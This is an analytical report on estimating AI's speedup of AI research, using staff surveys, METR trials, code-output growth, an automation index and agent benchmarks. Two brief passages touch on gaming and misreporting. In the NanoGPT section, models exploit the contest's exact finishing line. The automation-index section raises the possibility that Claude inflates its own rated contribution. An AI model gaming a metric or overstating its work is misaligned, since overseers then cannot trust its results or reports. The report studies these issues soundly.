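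The Mythos Preview card also reports a separate survey of 18 people on the model's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. "Productivity uplift" is at least as easy to misunderstand as "replace an entry-level researcher", so the uplift figure of 4 might well have dropped too if Anthropic had discussed that question with respondents.

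A fourfold speedup would probably have failed the test Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, which required a median speedup below threefold. By April 2026 the company no longer relied on that limit and based its safety judgement mainly on its daily experience that the model could not do the jobs of its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

### The Slack polls

The latest and least formal figures come from METR's November 2026 report. The Indian Express reports an average speedup of 12x, based on Slack polls and interviews with users of the best internal model. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, so the earlier figure was about 6x. But Infobae gives 12x as the upper end of the answers. If Infobae is right, the average was lower, and 12x should not be compared with the 4x for Mythos Preview.

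The doubling between the two polls might be more informative than the figure of 12. If staff overstate their speedup by the same factor in both polls, dividing one result by the other cancels the error. But this works only if similar people answered both polls, and the people with access to the best internal model may well be its keenest users. If researcher uplift really did double, Greenblatt's rule implies that research became about 1.5 times as fast.

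METR had better material than the polls. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw internal surveys of self-reported speedup for separate teams and held about 15 interviews with key staff. It called the self-reports "challenging to interpret", but concluded that the surveys and interviews were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. That is a weak claim, because a wide range of survey answers would be consistent with a doubling. With Greenblatt's range of labour exponents (0.3 to 0.7), doubling the speed of research alone requires a researcher uplift of about 2.7 to 10. Answers of 4 and 6 fall inside that range, and 12 would too if staff overstated their speedup even modestly.

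### What lies behind the rise

The clearest evidence that the models improved comes from usage records, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from about 10 to 21, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became somewhat harder. People who can leave the model alone for longer have more time for other work, so a rise in productivity is plausible, but the records do not measure its size.

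Part of that change comes from the tools around the model. Four of the seven researchers who tested Sonnet 4.5 said that most of their gain came from Claude Code rather than from the improvement over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.1. In the Opus 4.5 survey, most participants said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the tool contributed more than the model.

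These answers don't quite support that conclusion. Staff who lose Opus 4.5 can still use Claude Code with an older Claude model, whereas staff who lose Claude Code lose the whole tool. They were therefore comparing one step in model quality with everything Claude Code does for them, all of which depends on having a model. The answers do imply that a survey named after a new model mostly measures help that staff already had. For example, the 25% median gain for Sonnet 4.5 was not a 25% improvement over Opus 4.1.

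Another cause is that some staff run several agents at once, each a copy of the model working through a task by itself. This also makes the answers harder to interpret. The researcher who reported a gain of about 100% with Sonnet 4.5 now spent most of the working day managing multiple agents, and several participants in the Opus 4.5 survey also ran sessions in parallel. Someone managing four agents may feel like the head of a small team and answer "4 times", but under Greenblatt and Lifland's assumption about team size, four times the staff equals a researcher uplift of only about 2.6. As more people work this way, self-reports could rise considerably faster than researcher uplift.

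The published figures are not enough to separate the effects of these causes from those of changes in the surveys. The highest option on the August 2025 form was "over 100%", so nobody could have answered "12 times". The baseline also changed: the August form asked staff to compare themselves with "before", which for a recent hire could mean a time when AI tools were already common, while the survey on Mythos Preview specified a baseline of no AI at all. The rise from 1.5 to 12 is therefore not evidence that researcher uplift grew eightfold, and even the rise from 1.5 to 4 is based on two different questions put to different groups.

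The growth might look slower in a survey with fixed wording. METR's survey of technical workers asked the same question about three dates. Respondents said their work with AI was worth 1.3 times what it would be without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Their estimate grew by a factor of about 1.5 over the first year, whereas Anthropic's published figures rose by a factor of 2.7 in the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026. The comparison is rough, since METR's respondents were recalling the earlier value and were asked about the value of their work. Anthropic's staff also had access to stronger models, so some of the extra growth there may be real.

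## How accurate are workers' reports of their own speedup?

To report a speedup, workers have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. To check that guess, researchers have to time the same people with and without AI and ask them what difference it made. METR knows of only one study that did both, its own trial in early 2025. The developers in that trial thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

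### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real bug fixes and features that needed doing, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. When allowed AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

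Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

In terms of speed, the developers believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.8), but they had worked only 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

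The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

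The slowdown itself is now out of date. The developers knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to add, and Becker and colleagues warned that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might gain a lot even with the same tools. The tools have also changed greatly since then. By May 2026, according to METR (2026), AI could complete some software projects that take people days or weeks.

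The gap between believed and measured speedup may have persisted, but nobody has measured it again. Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial gives this explanation only limited support, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But Anthropic's heavy users have far more practice than that.

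### The trial that developers did not want to join

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (a 1.22x speedup), with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (a 1.04x speedup), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

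METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20, which would have counted as a tenfold speedup. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

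Unfinished tasks probably lowered the estimate further. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks made working without AI look faster than it was. Other developers ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how much time each task had taken.

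*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though the gain was modest.

In February, METR called the data very weak evidence about how much AI's help had grown since early 2025. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the same period, says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The wide intervals support the more cautious wording, although interviews with the developers also pointed to a real gain.

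METR is now considering other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay developers more. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding work back but would be less like their real jobs. A third option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would also solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and small effects would be harder to detect.

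METR (2026) also tried to estimate speedup without an experiment or workers' own guesses. It had an AI model use 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR divided these estimates by the time staff actually spent and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The method covers only tasks on which staff used Claude Code, so these are not speedups for their whole jobs. The time savings also don't measure whether the tasks were worth doing.

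### Speed and value

Workers' reports can be wrong because people misjudge time, and also because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR calculates the effect for an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. With AI, the engineer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, so the engineer must produce both for the work to have any value.

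| What the engineer compares | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Time needed for the new day's work | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 |

The first figure is too low because it ignores that the engineer can do more of the work that now takes less time. The third is too high because it counts each new code change as five hours saved, although the engineer would not have spent five hours on most of them. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the three figures always come in this order if people divide their time to produce the most value and if doubling every output doubles the value. Economists have long used the same result to put upper and lower bounds on changes in the cost of living.

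An employee who estimates how long last week's work would have taken without AI is estimating the third figure. A trial in which developers list their tasks before they know whether they can use AI measures something closer to the first. So the survey figure would tend to be too high and the trial figure too low, even if employees answered accurately and the trial were run perfectly.

The survey figure can be much too high if people spend a lot of time on what the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks", which they do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day on core work, which AI makes 1.3 times as fast, and half on extras, which AI makes 10 times as fast. Extras that would take an hour by hand are then worth 13% as much as core work that would take an hour by hand.

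Hours the day's tasks would take without AI: 4 × 1.3 + 4 × 10 = 45.2

Value, in hours of unaided core work: 4 × 1.3 + 4 × 10 × 0.13 = 10.4

The researcher could truthfully report a speedup of 5.65 times (45.2/8), but the day is worth only 1.3 times as much as a day without AI (10.4/8). A full day of core work with AI would also have been worth 10.4 hours, so the extras added nothing. They break even at 13% because 10 × 0.13 is 1.3, the same as the return on core work. If they were worth only 5%, the day's value would fall to 7.2 hours, less than the 8 hours the researcher could have produced without AI, and the reported speedup would still be 5.65 times.

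People who choose their tasks well would not do extras worth only 5%. Kwa uses this reasoning to estimate a minimum value for such work at METR. Most staff there get a speedup of less than 25 times on barely useful code, so that code should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code written by hand. His examples include making a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. But he also thinks people may write too much code because AI has made it fun, in which case the extra code could be worth less than this minimum.

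Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began making personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first try. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had made almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

Declining to do a task shows only that it is worth less than the time it would take, not that it is worth little. A tool worth 30 hours of someone's time is not worth building if it takes 40 hours, but if AI reduces that to one hour, building it gains 29 hours. The apps are stronger evidence of low value, because earlier AI tools had already made them quicker to build and he still had not built them. For AI research, the question is how much of the extra work resembles his apps and how much resembles the 30-hour tool, which the size of the time saving does not show.

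### Checking the answers of 349 workers

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 fits this pattern. The median estimates were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. METR had expected an even larger gap between the two, with many people switching to very different tasks.

Workers' answers can also be inaccurate when the question is about value. METR looked closely at seven people who had given a figure of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public output it could see, had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others, because their descriptions did not match what it knew of AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It knew too little about the other two to judge. METR had picked out the most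 extreme answers, so these cases are weaker evidence about the median answer.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates accordingly, but they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work.

The survey's figure for the past is another reason for doubt. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. METR notes that this is close to the gain that developers in its first trial believed they had at about that time, although the trial measured a slowdown. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, and some may really have gained, but their agreement with the developers is not evidence that either group was right.

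The respondents may also not be representative of technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI or have thought about it more than most.

### Could Anthropic's figure of 4 be right?

In April 2026, after Anthropic reported that staff rated themselves about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview, Greenblatt argued on Redwood Research's blog that this was very unlikely to be the true uplift to researchers. He based this on how much a fourfold uplift would shorten his forecasts. He would then expect AI to automate coding fully in about 1.3 years instead of 4, and to match people at AI research in about 2.5 years instead of 5, mostly because AI would already be much more capable than he had thought.

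This argument does not prove the figure wrong, because someone who trusted the survey could instead conclude that full automation is close. Greenblatt accepted this and said that a credible measurement would change his forecast. He also had some evidence from talking to Anthropic employees, but his alternative estimate of 1.55 was a low-confidence guess.

The error in METR's first trial gives a rough test of whether 4 could shrink that far. Developers thought their tasks had taken 80% of the time needed without AI, when they had taken 119%. They were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, or by 39 percentage points. Correcting other reports by that factor gives very different results from correcting them by 39 percentage points.

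| Reported speedup | Corrected by the same factor | Corrected by the same number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 8.1 times | 2.1 times |

Correcting by points turns 4 into almost exactly Greenblatt's guess, but this method fails for high figures because it caps the true speedup at 2.6 times, however large the reported one. Correcting by a factor seems more sensible and gives 2.7. If the employees were also reporting speed instead of value, and the two differ as much as they did in METR's survey, the estimate falls to between 1.3 and 1.8. That range includes Greenblatt's guess, but reaching it by this method requires assuming both kinds of error. We can't tell which of these figures is right from a correction based on 16 developers using the tools of early 2025.

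Online readers of Greenblatt's argument suggested other reasons why the figure might be too high. One pointed out that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has made much faster, and not yet of the slower tasks that will now fill their day. The same reader argued that most employees could be more than four times as fast while the company sped up much less, because work waits at the slowest step. Greenblatt agreed about the slow steps but doubted that they were the main explanation. Another reader replied that a company would presumably move people to the slow steps.

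Other readers thought a large gain was more believable. One noted that Anthropic had been updating its products, especially Claude Code, very quickly. That is evidence of faster engineering, but much weaker evidence of faster research. Another objected that Greenblatt would probably reject a fourfold figure whenever it appeared, and asked what would convince him.

Kwa makes the most detailed case for a high figure. He estimates researcher uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5 times, based on the growth in Anthropic's code output. He discounts the staff's figure of 4 because it is a self-report, but takes it as a sign that AI also helps with work other than coding. His estimate is well above Greenblatt's but well below 4.

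### When the questions push answers down

Flaws in a staff survey can also make AI look less useful than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several features of the survey that could have made the model look less capable than it was.

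The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer, though those probabilities would have very different implications for safety.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic was deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety rules. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and the table with the main question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.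 METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but following up only on the answers that implied a higher risk could only lower the reported risk.

METR rated the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. It considered two other issues more serious. The answers were coarse, and METR's own trials had led it to doubt that employees can judge AI's effect on their work. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

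These criticisms concern whether AI can replace a researcher, not how much faster it makes one. If the employees gave their productivity estimates on the same form, the framing may have lowered those too, partly offsetting the errors that inflate them. METR also objected to treating replacement as the only danger. AI that handled all the engineering, experiments and analysis could speed up research enormously even if people still chose the research direction, and a survey about replacement could fail to capture this.

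### What self-reports are still good for

METR still recommends surveys despite its findings, because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. Surveys can also cover models that outsiders cannot test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff's survey answers were, in Greenblatt's view, almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up their work.

Self-reports are probably better at showing how speedup changes over time than how large it is, as long as the same people answer the same question each time. METR wants to survey its respondents again, partly to see how AI's abilities change and partly to check whether the 2.5 times they predicted for March 2027 matches what they report then.

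METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom companies should ask. METR prefers managers and people who study productivity to the workers themselves, and wants larger samples. Greenblatt cares less about a representative sample and would ask employees who have thought about AI forecasting and understand exactly how the kinds of speedup differ. His approach makes sense if most of the error comes from misunderstood questions. A larger sample would have helped little with Mythos Preview, since according to METR the figure of 4 came from a Slack poll of 130 people, and it was still unclear what they had meant.

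METR's survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of that month's salary. METR gives this result little weight, partly because employers get most of the benefit of faster work and partly because Claude had estimated the salaries. It suggests asking employers instead, and making the choice real by taking away some people's AI tools for a month.

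## What does the growth in code output imply about researcher productivity?

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per day (that is, added them to the shared codebase) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure comes from records of code output, so it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of time. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting snippets for people to paste. It reached 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code.

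Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The overstatement can be large. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for about 14 billion in a year, but the world's programmers did not become 14 times as productive. In Anthropic's favour, the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, and many of them think that Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, is now about as good.

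### From 8 times the code to 2.8 times the output

In July 2026, Kwa calculated what an eightfold increase in code output would imply for researcher uplift. The calculation is his own, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He begins by assuming that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that AI helps only with code.

A researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. The simplest way to combine the two is the Cobb-Douglas form that Greenblatt uses for labour and compute:

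output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents reflect Kwa's assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If code grows 8 times and other work stays the same, output grows by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. (Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make research 1.77 times as fast.)

In this formula, researchers keep spending half their time on code however fast coding becomes. Whether they really would depends on how code and other work fit together. The two are complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes if one can stand in for the other, as when a researcher runs ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers both cases:

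output = (0.5 × code^ρ + 0.5 × other work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here code and other work are relative to their levels before AI. The elasticity σ is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes, and as it approaches 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If researchers divide their time as productively as they can, two equations connect researcher uplift (U), coding uplift (g) and the growth in code output (M):

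U = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published M, which is 8, but not g. For any given σ, we can solve the two equations for g and U. With σ = 2, for example, they become U = (g + 1)/2 and 8 = g²/U, which give a coding uplift (g) of 4.8 and a researcher uplift (U) of 2.91.

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
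|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Researcher uplift hardly changes with whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects offset each other. If they are complements, researchers put the time they save on coding into other work, so code output could have grown 8 times only if coding became enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If they are substitutes, researchers move their time into coding, so a much smaller coding uplift is enough to produce 8 times the code.

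Kwa rules out the top row because he doesn't believe that Anthropic's researchers code 114 times as fast, or that they spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Perfect complements, with σ = 0, are impossible because code output would have to stay in proportion to other work, which could at most double even if coding took no time. He therefore puts σ at 0.5 or more. For σ from 0.5 to 2, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

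This close agreement is partly luck. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by e², or about 7.4 times, and 8 is close to that. If code output doubled again to 16 times, the same equations would give values from 3.2 to 4.9 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2.

The uplift estimate depends far more on the share of time spent coding, which Kwa is unsure of, than on σ. In the Cobb-Douglas version, researcher uplift is 2x if coding was a third of the job before AI and 4.3x if it was 70%.

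### When some of the new code matters less

AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than important coding. In a second version of the model, Kwa separates the two and assumes that the speedup on important code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers write low-stakes code 8 times as fast, they write important code twice as fast.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on important code | Researcher uplift |
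|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The calculation seems to contain a small error. He uses one version of the CES formula to divide researchers' time between the two kinds of code and another to value the result, and the two versions match only in the 50% row. Using the first version throughout gives an uplift of about 2.4 to 2.8 instead of 2.33 to 2.66, so his conclusion that it is above 2 still holds.

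The cube root is a bigger worry because it means any large increase in low-stakes code counts as evidence that important code got faster to write too. If AI gave no help with important code, and each kind had taken half of coding time, the uplift would be about 1.8. Kwa considers such extreme cases unlikely because people now write very little code by hand.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. Their code changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57, though Kwa himself calls the central estimate sketchy. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the growth in code from 8 times to about 4.4 times, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

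Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth in code output. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he says newer models are not much wordier. If AI code was equally wordy throughout, wordiness does not inflate the growth since then. Output grew by a factor of 3.2 from late 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, which in the Cobb-Douglas version means that researcher uplift grew by a factor of about 1.8 in half a year.

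The level of uplift is harder to trust than its growth. For late 2025, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.6 without a correction for wordiness and 1.2 with it. In October 2025, Greenblatt thought 1.3 was too high for engineering alone, so the corrected figure fits his view much better. This is some reason to prefer the corrected figures, though Greenblatt was guessing too.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, commented on a draft that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Useful code output would then have grown by a factor of only about 2.7, which implies a 1.6-fold uplift. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift is plausible for a single researcher, but he thought Kwa was drawing too much from one metric.

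Some of the extra work is clearly useful, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. These figures don't measure how much the fixes sped up research, since reliable software also serves customers.

### Whose code, and whose time

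The count covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If salespeople began to code with Claude's help, they would probably lower the average. The average would rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa thinks neither effect is large, but Rush is less sure that the choice of population makes little difference.

Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the 8x figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people running many agents could account for much of the increase. If one contributor in ten wrote 53 times as much code as before and the other nine wrote 3 times as much, the average would still be 8. Applying the Cobb-Douglas formula to each person separately would then give an average uplift of 2.3 instead of 2.8.

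The model also assumes that people spend their time where it does the most good. Kwa expects exceptions, such as coding for fun, to distort the code count more as AI improves, but expects wordy code to inflate it by a roughly constant factor.

The assumption that AI helps only with code, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If AI made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median answer was 4 times as much output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. That would match the code figures only if other work also went twice as fast. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4.

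There is a little evidence that AI can help with research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and had its models, including Mythos Preview, propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion, but researchers who always followed its suggestions would often do worse.

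Faster coding can also create other work. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because people now produce so much code. If the extra reviewing cut researchers' other output by a fifth, the uplift would fall from 2.83 to about 2.5.

Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is also about 2.5, and he thinks it is probably above 2. That seems reasonable given his assumptions, but the code figures are also consistent with much lower values. If coding was a third of the job and only a third of the growth in code was real, the uplift would be 1.4, slightly below Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. Each condition is plausible, but both would have to hold.

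Kwa argues that code output is still a better starting point than coding uplift, because it reflects how people chose to spend their time. If Anthropic had instead reported that its staff code 8 times as fast, researcher uplift could range from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2.

### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

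The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as AI finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying the solution.

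To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains that the company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then studied how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. If Claude overstates its own contribution, the index will be too high, and using a second copy of the same model does little to prevent this.

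Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures are good evidence that staff now delegate much more, but they don't measure speed. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time that the work used to take, with 26% led by AI, 64% done in collaboration and 10% done with less help. If AI-led work goes 3 times as fast and collaborative work 1.3 times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.5 times as fast. If those speedups are instead 10 and 2.5 times, the whole job goes about 2.6 times as fast, but the index is still 26%.

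In this example, the speed of collaborative work matters more than the speed of AI-led work. If AI-led work took people no time and everything else went at its old speed, the job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Indian Express reports that METR examined Anthropic that autumn and attributed much of the company's acceleration to people using AI as a research assistant.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when people stop directing it closely, which might save them a lot of time or only a few messages. The tasks come from July 2026, so they also include work that people took on only because AI had made it easy.

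### What AI can achieve on a budget

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to measure AI's contribution in money. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and human researchers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR expects people to overtake agents as budgets grow because current agents find easy improvements quickly and then stop finding new ones. Running the same agent twice does not double the gain, since the second run tends to find the same kinds of improvement.

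METR estimated how much labor each 1% improvement takes in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and April 2026. Two leading contestants told METR that they spent about 142 hours on six changes that together improved the time by 9.8%. METR combined such accounts with an AI model's estimates for all the recent improvements and arrived at roughly 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

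METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and had them work alone for up to five days, starting from the record of March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were statistical noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and its $3,300 horizon is equivalent to about 22 hours of a contestant's work. METR estimates that people had put in about 1,650 hours in total, so it concluded that AI working alone had so far had a minimal effect on NanoGPT.

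These dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If people need $10,000 of labour for each 1% improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if they need $1,000, it falls to $120. The models' improvements varied in quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but the acceptable ideas produced only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Some of the remaining speedup came from exploiting the contest's exact finishing line, and much of what the models tried was "mostly fiddling with knobs".

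In a similar test with a very different result, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

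The two results are compatible, because contestants had already spent two years looking for improvements to NanoGPT, some with AI's help. A lab's main training programs probably resemble NanoGPT, in that many skilled people have worked on them for years, while the code for a new experiment may have many easy improvements that nobody has had time to make.

Neither test measures how much AI helps researchers, because the AI works alone in both. METR expects people and AI together to outperform either alone, at least when people use AI sensibly, but it did not measure this. Its method also needs a problem with a clear numerical goal, which much of AI research lacks.

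### Measures that labs could publish

Better data would have to come from the labs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Four concern only the oversight of AI, such as how often a company's checks catch an AI system trying to sabotage an experiment. The table lists the seven most relevant to speed.

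| Metric | What it would show | Why it does not settle the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score, year by year | How fast methods improve | AI, better data or larger training runs could be the cause |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Differences in performance on set tasks | Set tasks may not resemble real research |
| Staff surveys | How much people think they gain | People misjudge their own gains |
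| Researchers' time by activity, recorded by software | How much of the job is coding, directing AI or checking its work | It leaves out what people achieve in that time |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the same work | Hiring may grow while people are still needed for some steps |
| Compute by use, including the lab's own AI agents | How heavily staff rely on AI | More efficient models need less compute for the same work |
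| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether spending shifts from people to chips | Larger training runs and chip prices also change the share |

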